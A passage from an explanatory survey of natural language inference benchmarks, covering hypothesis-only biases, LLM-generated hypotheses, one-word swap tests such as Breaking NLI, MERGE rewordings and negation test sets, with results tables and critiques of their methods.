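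The dataset DPR uses one rule to write hypotheses for both labels. Its premises contain an ambiguous pronoun, as in "People raise dogs because they are obedient". Replacing "they" with "dogs" gives an entailed hypothesis, and replacing it with "people" gives one that is not entailed. The edit looks the same in both cases, and the hypothesis-only model did no better than chance. Common sense could have helped, since people are more likely to raise dogs because dogs are obedient than because people are. However, DPR may also be too small for a model to learn its clues.

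### Balancing negation in LawngNLI

Bruno and Roth (2022) deliberately balanced negation in *LawngNLI*, a dataset built from US court opinions. Judges often cite an earlier case and summarize its point in parentheses. To make an entailment pair, they used the summary as the hypothesis and the cited opinion as the premise. To make a contradiction, an algorithm added a negation to the summary, or removed one if it was already there. To make a neutral pair, another algorithm matched the summary with a similar opinion from a different case.

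They then gave every pair a twin with the same premise and the opposite negation. For example, one judge wrote in a summary that a city "did not act affirmatively" to increase the danger on a street, which the cited opinion supports. The twin says that the city did, which is a contradiction. The twin of a neutral pair is also neutral. As a result, between 57.9% and 58.6% of the hypotheses under each label contain a negative word. In a large training collection that combines ANLI with SNLI, MultiNLI and other data, about 7% of entailment and neutral hypotheses contain one, compared with 20% of contradiction hypotheses.

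Even so, hypothesis-only models that Bruno and Roth fine-tuned on LawngNLI scored between 49% and 54%, when guessing would score 33%. This may be because entailed hypotheses keep a judge's original wording, or close to it, while the algorithm changed the wording of contradictions. Neutral hypotheses are half one and half the other. If a classifier could always detect the algorithm's changes, it would score two thirds by answering "contradiction" when it found them and "entailment" otherwise. The twins balance negation but leave editing linked to contradiction. Clumsy phrasing could reveal the edits, although a model might also use its knowledge of the law to recognize that a judge's original statement is correct.

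Models that saw only the short version of the premise scored 49% to 52%. Since twins share a premise, the premise alone cannot help a model tell entailment from contradiction. The models must have been recognizing neutral pairs, probably from the kind of opinion the matching algorithm tends to select.

### Hypotheses from language models

Language models don't follow a fixed editing rule, so their hypotheses might be expected to vary more. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, tested this by giving GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral nearly the same instructions that SNLI's crowd workers had received. Each model wrote hypotheses for a third of the premises in SNLI's training set, which produced 133,629 pairs per model. They then trained BERT on the hypotheses alone from each source and tested it on all the sources:

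| BERT's training hypotheses | Tested on SNLI | Tested on Llama 2 | Tested on Mistral | Tested on GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 72% | 70% | 65% | 88% |
| Llama 2 | 58% | 91% | 70% | 81% |
| Mistral | 51% | 77% | 86% | 72% |
| GPT-4 | 65% | 73% | 68% | 96% |

Hypotheses written by language models contained much stronger clues than those written by crowd workers. BERT scored between 86% and 96% when the training and test hypotheses came from the same language model, compared with 72% for the crowd workers' hypotheses.

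The language models reused phrases far more than people did. GPT-4 contradicted the premise "Two women are hiking in the wilderness" with "Two women are swimming in a pool". "Swimming in a pool" contradicts almost any caption without a pool in it, and GPT-4 used it in more than 10,000 contradictions, over a fifth of those it wrote for the training set. By comparison, "sleeping", a favorite of the crowd workers, appears in about 3% of the contradictions in an SNLI sample of the same size. Mistral used "sitting on a bench" more than 10,000 times.

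This repetition makes the datasets very easy to classify. In the fuller version of the study, *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, a simple classifier limited to the ten most informative words in each dataset scored above 60% on the hypotheses from every language model. On SNLI, it was barely more accurate than always guessing the most common label.

Some of the repeated words came from the examples in the prompt. SNLI's sample contradiction is "The pets are sitting on a couch", and "The", "sitting" and "couch" became clues to contradiction in Mistral's hypotheses. "There" is the first word of the sample entailment, and 99% of Mistral's hypotheses containing it are entailments. Gururangan and colleagues suspected that examples had influenced the crowd workers in a similar way, but the evidence is stronger for the language models because the copied words are so frequent.

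The clues also carry over from one source to another. BERT trained on SNLI's hypotheses scored 88% on GPT-4's hypotheses and 72% on SNLI's own. GPT-4 apparently used many of the same strategies as SNLI's workers, such as using general words for entailments and adding purposes for neutral hypotheses, but applied them more consistently. Copying is a less likely explanation, because the language models' hypotheses shared few words with the SNLI hypotheses for the same premise and label, and a manual review of thousands of examples suggested that they were not paraphrases either.

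Checking the labels would not have exposed these clues. Proebsting and Poliak agreed with 94.3% of the labels in their sample of GPT-4's pairs and 92.7% in their SNLI sample, so the dataset with the strongest clues also had the most accurate labels. The generators date from 2023 and the researchers did not filter their output. Newer models or more careful prompts may produce weaker clues, but a dataset's makers would still need to measure them.

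### Does training on model-written pairs make a model less robust?

If model-written pairs contain strong clues, a model trained on them might rely more on shortcuts. Zhang and Pavlick (2025) tested one case of this in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 2 to classify MultiNLI pairs and another to write similar pairs. They then trained the classifier further on up to 73,080 of these new pairs and tested it on HANS, where a hypothesis can repeat the premise's words without following from it.

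They expected accuracy to rise on MultiNLI and fall on HANS. Of the six starting classifiers, which had been trained on between zero and about 392,000 MultiNLI pairs, only the one trained on 20,000 clearly showed this pattern. The classifier with the most training also lost accuracy on HANS, but not steadily. In most settings, further training on original MultiNLI pairs raised HANS accuracy more, or lowered it less, than further training on model-written pairs.

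A count of the training pairs helps explain why the effect was small. Hypotheses that use only words from the premise make up 1.6% of entailed hypotheses in the original data and 3.9% in the model-written data, but they also became more common under the other labels. Their link to entailment therefore hardly changed. With the labels weighted equally, about 90% of these hypotheses are entailments in the original data and 91% in the model-written data.

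Zhang and Pavlick also selected a biased set of model-written pairs, in which every entailed hypothesis used only the premise's words and no other hypothesis did. Training on this set pushed accuracy towards zero on the HANS items where the words overlap but the hypothesis doesn't follow. Model-written data can therefore strengthen a shortcut if the shortcut is linked strongly enough to the label.

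These results are compatible with those of Proebsting and Poliak. Zhang and Pavlick's generator was trained on MultiNLI, so it probably reproduced more of that dataset's variety than a model given a short prompt would. HANS also tests only overlap shortcuts, so it would not detect a model that had learned to associate swimming pools with contradiction.

### Making pairs with too little information

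The same mechanism can operate through the premise. Fact verification is a close relative of NLI in which a system decides whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it, or provides too little information. The evidence corresponds to the premise, the claim to the hypothesis, and "not enough information" to the neutral label. For examples with that label, a dataset's makers have to find evidence that neither supports nor refutes the claim, which they can do in several ways.

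Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, compared these methods on SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims. They kept the label set and the mix of claims the same and changed only the evidence in the "not enough information" items. Then they tested each trained model on 54 difficult items that people had checked, in which the evidence was relevant but inconclusive:

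| Evidence in the "not enough information" training items | Difficult items labeled correctly |
|---|---|
| A fixed placeholder, such as an empty field | 0% |
| A passage on an unrelated topic | 22% |
| Sentences from a cited document that don't settle the claim | 68% |
| Inconclusive passages that share many words with the claim | 69% |
| A mixture of five methods | 92% |

The models in the table are versions of DeBERTa, a relative of BERT. After training on placeholders, DeBERTa recognized every placeholder in the test data and none of the difficult items. It had learned to detect missing evidence, which is much easier than judging whether evidence is sufficient. Placeholders are a deliberately extreme case. The result for unrelated passages matters more in practice because random pairing is an easy way to produce neutral items. Such pairing seems to teach a model mainly to detect a change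 of topic.

Fine-tuning on placeholders can make a model lose an ability it already had. Qiu and colleagues prompted Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose language model, without fine-tuning it, and it labeled 96% of the difficult items correctly. That figure somewhat overstates its ability, because the model gave the "not enough information" answer too often in general. After fine-tuning on placeholders, however, it labeled only 1% correctly. When fine-tuned on the mixture instead, it labeled 86% correctly and used the three labels in a more balanced way.

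Even when the methods are mixed, each one produces only "not enough information" items, so a model could learn a separate clue for each method. Qiu and colleagues found that superficial features such as length and word overlap differ between the methods, even among items that people had confirmed as inconclusive. The 92% may therefore include some items that the model recognized by how their evidence was selected. A fairer test would use a method absent from the training data.

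## What happens when one word is swapped for another?

In 2018, Glockner and colleagues changed single words in photo captions to build a test set that other researchers call Breaking NLI. Strong NLI models failed on pairs of original and changed captions that people found easy. The two sentences in each pair are otherwise identical, so if a model gets a pair wrong, the likely cause is how it handled the two words that differ.

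### Building the test

Glockner and colleagues took their premises from SNLI's training set, so models trained on SNLI had already seen these captions. They collected replacement words from websites for English learners, sorted them into categories such as colors, drinks and countries, and added antonyms from WordNet, a large hand-built database of relations between words.

A program then made the swaps. It used synonyms and hypernyms to create entailments, and antonyms and co-hyponyms to create contradictions. It had no rule for neutral pairs, but a few swaps produced them, such as changing "A couple drinking wine" to "A couple drinking champagne". The program could also insert a short phrase such as "electric guitar", and it adjusted articles and prepositions where necessary.

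Every replacement word occurs in SNLI's training data, though "Portugal" occurs in only one example. A model therefore can't fail merely because a word was absent from training.

Two checks followed. The first discarded a hypothesis if the new word and its neighbor formed a two-word sequence that occurs fewer than ten times in Wikipedia. In the second, three crowd workers answered three yes-or-no questions about each remaining pair:

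1. Do the sentences describe the same event?
2. Does the hypothesis add new information to the premise?
3. Is the hypothesis incorrect or ungrammatical?

A pair was removed if any annotator answered "yes" to the third question. Otherwise, the majority's answers determined the label. The label was contradiction if the sentences described different events. If they described the same event, the label was neutral when the hypothesis added information and entailment when it added none.

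This left 8,193 pairs, of which seven in eight were contradictions. Glockner and colleagues estimated that people would label 94.1% of the pairs correctly, compared with 87.7% on SNLI's own test set.

A few labels are still doubtful. Li, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Several Experiments on Investigating Pretraining and Knowledge-Enhanced Models for Natural Language Inference*, point to a caption about a woman at a market with "onions, eggs, tomatoes, beans, and many other things". The pair is labeled neutral when "carrots" replaces "tomatoes", but contradiction when "pumpkins" does. Neutral seems right for both, since the "many other things" could include either vegetable.

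### The drop in accuracy

Glockner and colleagues tested three models that learned only from sentence pairs and ready-made word embeddings. They also tested KIM, a version of ESIM that receives WordNet's relations between the words of the two sentences. All four had trained on SNLI:

| Model | SNLI test set | One-word swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 84.7% | 51.9% |
| Residual-Stacked-Encoder | 86.0% | 62.2% |
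| ESIM | 87.9% | 65.6% |
| KIM | 88.6% | 83.5% |
| People (estimate) | 87.7% | 94.1% |

KIM beat ESIM by less than a point on SNLI's own test set but by 18 points on the swapped-word examples. Knowing how words are related evidently does little to raise a model's score on the SNLI test set. A program that looked up the two words in WordNet and answered from their relation alone, with no training on sentences, scored 85.8% on the swapped-word examples.

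The effect of more training data depended on the dataset. Adding MultiNLI raised ESIM's accuracy to 74.9% and Decomposable Attention's to 65.8%. Adding SciTail, a smaller dataset built from science exams, raised ESIM's accuracy by only two points and lowered Decomposable Attention's by three.

The totals conceal very large differences between kinds of word:

| Category | Example | Pairs | Decomposable Attention | ESIM | KIM |
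|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colors | red → blue | 699 | 85.0% | 96.1% | 98.3% |
| Antonyms | loves → dislikes | 1,147 | 41.6% | 70.4% | 86.5% |
| Countries | Mexico → Peru | 613 | 15.2% | 25.4% | 70.8% |
| Ordinals | fifth → 16th | 663 | 2.1% | 21.0% | 56.6% |
| Planets | Mars → Venus | 60 | 31.7% | 3.3% | 5.0% |
| Synonyms | happy → joyful | 894 | 97.5% | 99.7% | 92.1% |

The synonym pairs are mostly entailments, and the other categories are mostly contradictions. Apart from the antonyms, the contradictions all depend on the principle that, under SNLI's same-event convention, a thing of one kind isn't also a thing of a sibling kind. A model that had learned this principle, and which words are siblings, should do about equally well on colors and planets. ESIM labeled 96% of the color swaps correctly, but only 2 of the 60 planet swaps.

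Models with similar overall scores can also have different weaknesses. In *Sentence Embeddings in NLI with Iterative Refinement Encoders* (2018), two models that encode each sentence separately scored 65.1% and 65.6% on this test. The first was especially good at antonyms, while the second did well on words for drinks, instruments and planets.

### Similar vectors and missing examples

Glockner and colleagues suggest that the errors come from how these models represent words. "Mexico" and "Peru" occur in similar contexts, so their embeddings (the vectors that represent them) are similar, as are those of many synonyms. Similarity between embeddings therefore can't show whether two words mean the same thing or exclude each other.

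This matters most for Decomposable Attention, which relies on matching similar words and doesn't adjust its embeddings during training. Glockner and colleagues grouped its results on contradictions by the cosine similarity between the original word and its replacement, which is 1 when their vectors point in the same direction. Accuracy fell steadily, from 46.2% for similarities between 0.5 and 0.6 to 20.2% for those above 0.9.

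ESIM does adjust its embeddings, so it can learn from training examples that two similar words conflict. For each swapped pair, Glockner and colleagues counted the SNLI training contradictions that had the first word in the premise and the second in the hypothesis:

| Training contradictions with this word pair | ESIM's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40.2% |
| 1–4 | 70.6% |
| 5–9 | 91.4% |
| 10–49 | 92.1% |
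| 50–99 | 97.5% |
| 100 or more | 98.5% |

ESIM apparently learned these facts pair by pair. Learning that countries exclude one another this way is very inefficient, since 195 countries form 37,830 ordered pairs. However, the table shows only a correlation. Word pairs that are common in captions, such as colors, may be easier for other reasons, and the comparison did not test whether adding examples of a rare pair would raise accuracy on it.

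The similarity explanation is also incomplete. Residual-Stacked-Encoder, which doesn't match words between the two sentences, got 66.2% of the country swaps right, compared with ESIM's 25.4%, which suggests that matching similar words causes some of the errors. But the same model got only 5.4% of the ordinal swaps right, so avoiding word matching doesn't prevent them all.

Giving a model the missing facts does not ensure that it uses them. KIM has access to WordNet's relations but got 3 of the 60 planet swaps right, whereas the WordNet lookup program got all 60 right.

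### Why high scores on synonyms can mislead

Decomposable Attention and ESIM labeled more than 97% of the synonym swaps correctly, far above the lookup program's 70.5%. But these models also confuse Mexico with Peru, so they probably don't have an excellent grasp of synonyms. Glockner and colleagues suggest that the models answered "entailment" because the two sentences shared nearly all their words. A model that always did this would score 100% on true synonyms without knowing that "joyful" means "happy".

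Telling these possibilities apart requires knowing how often the model answers "entailment" when the words *aren't* synonyms. Li and colleagues retested several models on the same pairs and reported each label's recall (the share of pairs with that label that the model labeled correctly) and precision (the share of the model's answers with that label that were correct). ESIM's recall for entailment was 99.4%, but its precision was only 22.6%. So it must have answered "entailment" for about 4,300 of the 8,193 pairs, although only 982 are entailments.

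Put another way, ESIM answered "entailment" for 99% of the entailment pairs and for about 46% of all the others. For BERT, the corresponding figures were 98% and about 3%. The two models have almost the same accuracy on entailments, but BERT's result is good evidence that it can distinguish synonyms from conflicting words, while ESIM's is weak evidence. (This copy of ESIM did worse overall than the one Glockner and colleagues tested, so its numbers may exaggerate the problem.)

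Li and colleagues also found that the set barely tests hypernyms. Only 32 of its 982 entailments are one-way, as when a more general word replaces a specific one. In the rest, each sentence entails the other. When they reversed the 32 pairs, the share that BERT labeled as entailment fell by 97 percentage points, as it should, because a general statement doesn't entail a more specific one. ESIM's share fell by only 25 points. However, the sample is very small, and its sentences are plain captions without negation, which can reverse which substitutions are valid.

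### Later models

Models improved soon after the failures of 2018. In *Probing Natural Language Inference Models through Semantic Fragments*, Richardson, Hu and colleagues (2019) found that BERT scored 94.3% on the one-word swaps after training on SNLI alone, and up to 95.8% with MultiNLI added. Both scores are slightly above the estimate for people.

BERT's advantage over ESIM is unlikely to come from learning more word pairs from SNLI. In *Adversarial Analysis of Natural Language Inference Systems*, Chien and Kalita (2019) fine-tuned their models on MultiNLI instead, and BERT still scored 92.2% in its smaller version and 94.2% in its larger one. They credit pretraining on large amounts of ordinary text. That seems right, since predicting missing words requires a model to distinguish words that suit a context from words that merely resemble them.

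By 2023 the word-swap test was too easy to be informative. In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned 19 models and found that models of various types and sizes handled the swaps well. The best score was 97.9%, almost seven points higher than the same model's score on ordinary test data.

A model that does well on these swaps may still do poorly on other tests, even ones with similar edits. Li and colleagues also tested BERT on antonym swaps in MultiNLI sentences, where it scored only 56.1%. The BERT models in Richardson and colleagues' study scored 46% to 47% on simple logic problems about who had visited which place or who was taller. Always choosing the most common label would have scored about 35%. The best score Gupta and colleagues recorded on the hardest part of ANLI was 49.6%.

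There is much less evidence on prompted models. Noble, Blanck and Wijnholds (2025), in *In the Mood for Inference*, tested Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, on a set that mixes Glockner's pairs with pairs from another source and has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment. When the prompt asked for the label alone, Zephyr correctly labeled 6.7% of the entailment pairs and 94.6% of the non-entailment pairs. The average is about 51%, close to the 50% it could get by ignoring the sentences. Zephyr rarely answered "entailment", whereas ESIM gave that answer too often. When the prompt asked Zephyr to write both sentences as logical formulas before answering, the figures rose to 25.0% and 97.3%.

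Other early results were also poor. *Language models are not naysayers* (2023) reports that prompted models were far worse at distinguishing synonyms from antonyms than a fine-tuned BERT, which scored 92.5%. Gupta and colleagues found that the 7-billion-parameter Mistral, given a few worked examples, scored below 70% even on ordinary NLI test data. *Lost in Inference* found that prompted models of every size it tested needed at least one example to reach reasonable accuracy.

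These models are all small or early, so their scores are a poor guide to current models, which would probably get most of the swaps right. A fair test of those models would also have to include the same-event convention in the prompt.

### Swapping the same word in both sentences

Glockner's swaps test whether a model responds correctly to a word that affects the answer. Another kind of swap replaces a word that has no bearing on the answer, to test whether the model's prediction stays the same. For example, "A yellow dog is running in a field near a mountain" entails "A yellow dog is running outdoors". If "teenage" replaces "yellow" in both sentences, the first still entails the second, so the prediction should not change.

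Zgreabăn, Deoskar and Abzianidze (2025), in *MERGE*, built a test from swaps of this kind. They started from SNLI and MultiNLI pairs, which they call seeds, and looked for a noun, verb or adjective that occurs in both sentences. They hid that word and asked several models of BERT's type to suggest replacements. A suggestion had to meet four conditions:

- It suited both sentences.
- It belonged to the same word class as the original.
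- It was at least as probable as the original in that position.
- It did not already occur in the pair.

The last condition keeps the swap from changing the label. "Two poodles and a boy swim" entails "Only one boy swims", but replacing "boy" with "poodle" would produce a contradiction.

The method works fairly well. One of the researchers checked a final sample of 100 variants from each of three test sets and rated 91 of the SNLI variants and at least 98 from each MultiNLI set as good. The others had fluency problems, but none had a changed label.

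The variants also keep the clues that models tend to use, such as sentence length and the overlap between the two sentences. Hypothesis-only baselines scored 57% on the SNLI variants and 51% on the MultiNLI ones, when guessing would score 33%. Zgreabăn and colleagues kept these clues deliberately, so that missing clues couldn't explain a model's failure. But because the clues remain, a correct answer doesn't prove that the model made the inference.

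Models did about as well on individual variants as on the seeds. Zgreabăn and colleagues also applied a stricter measure, which counts a seed as correct only if the model labels a minimum share of its variants correctly. For most models, the score on this measure equaled ordinary accuracy on the seeds when the required share was around 50%. The highest share they highlight is 58%. They conclude that the models generalize poorly, because requiring a larger share lowers the score below seed accuracy.

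### Does accuracy really hold for only half the variants?

A low score at the strictest setting can result from an ordinary error rate, with no special sensitivity to rewording. For example, if a model is right on 90% of seeds and 90% of variants, and its errors are independent, it has a 12% chance (0.9^20) of getting all 20 variants of a seed right. The finding therefore doesn't mean that a model that understands a seed fails on half of its rewordings.

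The 50% figure has a more basic problem. Compare this model with a second one that is also right on 90% of variants but whose errors are concentrated in a few seeds. It gets all 20 variants right for 85% of seeds, exactly 10 right for another 10% of seeds, and none right for the remaining 5%:

| Variants that must be right | Seeds counted as correct, independent errors | Seeds counted as correct, concentrated errors |
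|---|---|---|
| 10 of 20 | 100% | 95% |
| 12 of 20 | 100% | 85% |
| 16 of 20 | 96% | 85% |
| 17 of 20 | 87% | 85% |
| 18 of 20 | 68% | 85% |
| 20 of 20 | 12% | 85% |

The second model is far more consistent, getting every variant right for 85% of seeds compared with 12% for the first model. But the first model scores higher when only half the variants must be right. The second model's score drops below 90% as soon as the requirement exceeds half, while the first model's stays above 90% up to a requirement of 16 out of 20.

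Some such crossing point is almost inevitable. A seed with 13 correct variants passes the test when the requirement is any number from 1 to 13, so it passes 13 of the 20 possible tests. A model's average score across all 20 requirements therefore equals its accuracy on individual variants. If that accuracy is also 90%, any score above 90% at a lenient requirement has to be offset by a score below 90% at a strict one. A crossing near the middle means the gains and losses on either side are about equal, but it doesn't show how large they are.

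How steeply a model's score falls as the required share of correct variants rises, and its score when every variant must be right, are better measures of consistency than the crossing point. Llama-3.1-8B, one of two prompted models Zgreabăn and colleagues tested, had the highest crossing point on one of the MultiNLI sets, at about 54%, but its score also fell especially steeply. For the models they compared statistically, scores were significantly below seed accuracy once the required share reached 60%.

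The errors do not seem to be independent. Models labeled 97% of variants correctly when they had been right on the seed, but only about 80% when they had been wrong on it. Some of this clustering comes from bad labels. Every fine-tuned model got the same 16 SNLI seeds wrong, and annotators had often disagreed about such seeds. In one, two people "sign copies of books", and the hypothesis has them signing "their latest novel". Three of five annotators called that an entailment, but the premise doesn't show that the books are novels, or recent.

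The kind of word replaced also seems to matter. Zgreabăn and colleagues report that replacing verbs generally causes the most trouble and replacing adjectives the least, but the order can change. Under strict requirements in SNLI, replacing nouns caused more trouble than replacing verbs. They compared word classes using only one model, ALBERT-XXL, and some of the comparisons use fewer than a hundred seeds.

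Replacing the shared word with a scrambled string of letters produced the lowest scores of any kind of replacement under lenient requirements, but the highest under very strict ones. One possible reason is that a meaningless string gives a model little information beyond its appearance in both sentences, whereas a real word has associations that can change the answer.

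## What happens when a negation is added?

Adding "not" is a smaller edit than swapping a noun, but its effect on the label is harder to predict. Because negative words are a clue to contradiction in crowd workers' hypotheses, a model can learn to answer "contradiction" whenever it finds one. Four versions of an invented pair, all about the same man, show where this shortcut fails:

| Sentence with "not" | Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
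|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | The man is playing a guitar | The man is playing an instrument | Entailment |
| Hypothesis | The man is playing a guitar | The man is not playing an instrument | Contradiction |
| Premise | The man is not playing a guitar | The man is playing an instrument | Neutral |
| Both | The man is not playing a guitar | The man is not playing an instrument | Neutral |

The shortcut is right for only one of the three pairs that contain "not". In the last two pairs, the man might be playing a flute, so the premise neither entails nor contradicts the hypothesis. The label also depends on the other words. Swapping "guitar" and "instrument" in the last pair makes it an entailment, because a man who is playing no instrument can't be playing a guitar.

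A model can also make the opposite mistake and ignore the negation. It would then label all four pairs "entailment". A test that detects one of these errors may not detect the other.

### Negations that leave the label alone

*Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (2018) introduced a test for models that give negation too much weight, which appends "and false is not true" to every hypothesis in MultiNLI's development set. *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020), which applies the test to later models, gives an example in which the premise is "Then he ran" and the hypothesis becomes "He ran like an athlete and false is not true".

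The added clause is always true, and joining a true clause to a hypothesis with "and" doesn't change whether the whole is true:

hypothesis ∧ True = hypothesis

Every pair therefore keeps its original label. A companion test appends "and true is true" instead. Both endings are odd and lower lexical overlap by adding words that the premise usually lacks. If a model loses more accuracy with "and false is not true", the extra loss probably comes from the word "not", although "false" might also suggest a contradiction. The odd wording seems to cause people little trouble, since a check of the "and true is true" items found 91% agreement with the original labels.

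However, a model that ignored every "not" would pass the negation test. To test whether a model uses negation correctly, researchers need negations that affect the answer.

### Negations that can change the label

In *An Analysis of Natural Language Inference Benchmarks through the Lens of Negation*, Hossain, Kovatchev and colleagues (2020) found that NLI benchmarks under-represent negation and that a reader can often ignore it and still choose the right label. About a quarter of English sentences contain a negation, but in *Negation*, Vrabcová, Kadlčík and colleagues (2025) found that fewer than 5% of SNLI's test hypotheses do.

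Hossain and colleagues therefore made their own pairs. They took 500 pairs from each of SNLI, MultiNLI and RTE and added a negation to the main verb of the premise, the hypothesis or both. Each original pair produced three new ones, for a total of 4,500, which people then labeled. Rezaei and Blanco (2025), in *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation*, give these examples:

| Source | Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
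|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | A very thin, black dog running in a field. | The dog is not in the house. | Entailment |
| MultiNLI | His knees were not bent. | He bent his legs. | Contradiction |
| RTE | Green cards are not becoming more difficult to obtain. | Green card is not now difficult to receive. | Entailment |

The SNLI pair is a good counterexample to the shortcut, because its hypothesis contains "not" and still follows from the premise. The RTE label is doubtful, because green cards may already be difficult to obtain without becoming more difficult to obtain.

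Rezaei and Blanco fine-tuned several models on each benchmark's ordinary training data and then tested them on the new pairs. The table compares BERT-base, the smaller version of BERT, with RoBERTa-large:

| Benchmark | Model | All original pairs | Original pairs with a negation | New negated pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | BERT-base | 89.9% | 89.4% | 44.8% |
| SNLI | RoBERTa-large | 93.1% | 93.1% | 56.0% |
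| MultiNLI | BERT-base | 84.5% | 84.3% | 63.5% |
| MultiNLI | RoBERTa-large | 90.6% | 90.7% | 69.9% |
| RTE | BERT-base | 64.6% | 53.7% | 52.7% |
| RTE | RoBERTa-large | 83.4% | 92.7% | 84.7% |

On SNLI and MultiNLI, both models did about as well on the original pairs with a negation as on the original pairs overall. This doesn't show that they handled negation well, because a negation in the original data is often either irrelevant or a reliable clue to contradiction. When Hossain and colleagues removed this pattern, BERT-base's accuracy on SNLI fell by half.

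### Does the shortcut explain the errors?

The errors depend heavily on which sentence contains the negation:

| Benchmark | Model | Premise only | Hypothesis only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | BERT-base | 32.6% | 58.8% | 41.8% |
| SNLI | RoBERTa-large | 51.4% | 69.4% | 47.2% |
| MultiNLI | BERT-base | 62.0% | 65.6% | 63.0% |
| MultiNLI | RoBERTa-large | 70.0% | 73.2% | 66.4% |
| RTE | BERT-base | 55.6% | 40.2% | 62.4% |
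| RTE | RoBERTa-large | 90.4% | 87.6% | 76.2% |

On SNLI, BERT-base did best when only the hypothesis contained the added negation. This fits the shortcut of predicting contradiction when the hypothesis contains a negation, because adding "not" to an entailed hypothesis produces a contradiction.

But BERT-base must have been doing more than always answering "contradiction". Adding "not" to the hypothesis turns entailments into contradictions, leaves most neutral pairs neutral, and turns contradictions into entailments or neutral pairs. If the 500 original SNLI pairs were evenly split among the three labels, always answering "contradiction" would be right about a third of the time, well below BERT-base's 58.8%.

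Unfamiliar premises may also contribute. A model trained on SNLI's photo captions has probably seen very few premises that describe what is *not* happening. That would explain why BERT-base did badly whenever the premise contained an added negation, with or without one in the hypothesis. It would also explain the smaller differences on MultiNLI, whose premises are more varied.

RTE shows the opposite pattern for BERT-base, which did worst when only the hypothesis contained the added negation. This version of RTE has just two labels, entailment and not entailment, so the equivalent shortcut is to answer "not entailment" when there is a negative word. That should work very well here, because adding "not" produces a non-entailed hypothesis unless the premise contradicted the original one. Yet BERT-base was right on only 40.2% of these pairs. If most of them are non-entailments, it must often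 have answered "entailment", as though the "not" were absent. Counting the labels for each placement of the negation would test this explanation.

BERT-base also did poorly on RTE in general, scoring 64.6% on the original pairs with only two labels to choose from. RoBERTa-large, which learned the task much better, scored 87.6% when negation was added only to the hypothesis. It scored lowest on all three benchmarks when negation was added to both sentences.

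The shortcut therefore explains some errors on SNLI, but it doesn't explain failures on negation in general. BERT-base seems to have given "not" too little weight on RTE.

Rezaei and Blanco tried to improve the models with extra pretraining on Wikipedia. In one task, a model is given a sentence such as "The computer screen stayed blank" and must predict whether a second sentence came next. The true continuation is "It didn't display any images", and the false one is "It displayed some images". A program makes the false versions by adding a negation to half the continuations and removing one from the other half, so the presence of a negation doesn't reveal the answer.

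After this exercise, BERT-large's accuracy on RTE pairs rose from 40.8% to 91.0% when only the hypothesis was negated, but just from 62.4% to 65.6% when both sentences were. A model that had only learned to answer "not entailment" when one sentence contains an extra negation would show much the same pattern, so the large gain may reflect a new shortcut. On the SNLI pairs, where the labels distinguish neutral from contradiction, BERT-large gained less than three points overall.

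### How much of the sentence does "not" apply to?

A negation's scope is the part of the sentence it applies to. Hossain and colleagues attached every negation to a main verb, where the scope is usually the whole clause. In "They saw not one but three dolphins", by contrast, "not" applies only to "one", so the sentence still means they saw dolphins.

Truong, Cohn and colleagues (2022), in *Not another Negation Benchmark*, built a diagnostic set of 258 pairs called NaN-NLI around negations of this kind. They took premises from a reference grammar of English and wrote about five hypotheses for each, changing as little as possible. The table shows their ten editing operations and the error rates of a RoBERTa model that they had fine-tuned on MultiNLI and then on Hossain and colleagues' negated MultiNLI pairs:

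| Operation | Example | Uses | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add or delete a negation | Not even Ed approved → Even Ed approved | 130 | 36.4% |
| Move the negation | here not ten minutes ago → not here ten minutes ago | 101 | 32.7% |
| Change an indefinite quantity | rarely goes out → never goes out | 74 | 48.6% |
| Delete a clause or part of one | Not often do we see her lose her cool → We do not see her often | 36 | 33.3% |
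| Change a number | Not for the first time → for the second time | 27 | 33.3% |
| Change a comparison | not one mistake → less than one mistake | 20 | 65.0% |
| Change "even" or "only" | Not even Ed → Not only Ed | 16 | 37.5% |
| Change other words | a not very amicable discussion → did not have discussion | 13 | 30.8% |
| Change the form of the negation | not common → uncommon | 6 | 33.3% |
| Change the sentence structure | Not an accomplished dancer, he… → …because he was not an accomplished dancer | 4 | 0.0% |

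The model had the most trouble with quantities. It made errors in 13 of the 20 cases where a comparison was changed, but in only about a third of those where the negation was moved. More than half of the hypotheses combine two or more edits, however, so these rates don't isolate the effect of each one.

The construction in the premise made an even larger difference:

| Construction in the premise | Error rate |
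|---|---|
| "Not" with a quantity, as in "not many" | 55.9% |
| "Not" with a negative prefix, as in "not unattractive" | 42.3% |
| Words such as "never" and "rarely" | 33.3% |
| "Not" with a word of degree, as in "not very confident" | 30.0% |
| "Not" with "even" or "only" | 26.1% |
| "Not" in a clause without a verb, as in "someone not afraid of taking risks" | 7.7% |
| "Not" with a prepositional phrase, as in "not for the first time" | 6.7% |
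| "Not" in a contrast, as in "not on Friday but on Saturday" | 0.0% |
| "Not that", as in "not that you'll have any need of them" | 0.0% |

The model could evidently handle some negations with a narrow scope. It did very well when a phrase or clause boundary marked the end of the scope, but badly when it had to work out which quantities a negation rules out. For example, given the premise "Not one, not two, but three of them made the mistake", it correctly answered "entailment" for "More than two of them made the mistake", but gave the same answer for "More than three of them made the mistake", which contradicts the premise.

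Not every recorded error is clearly the model's fault. One premise states that a company was in the top ten "not two years ago", which normally means less than two years ago. The hypothesis is that it was in the top ten one year ago, which Truong and colleagues label a contradiction. The model answered "neutral", which seems better, because the company could have been in the top ten on both dates.

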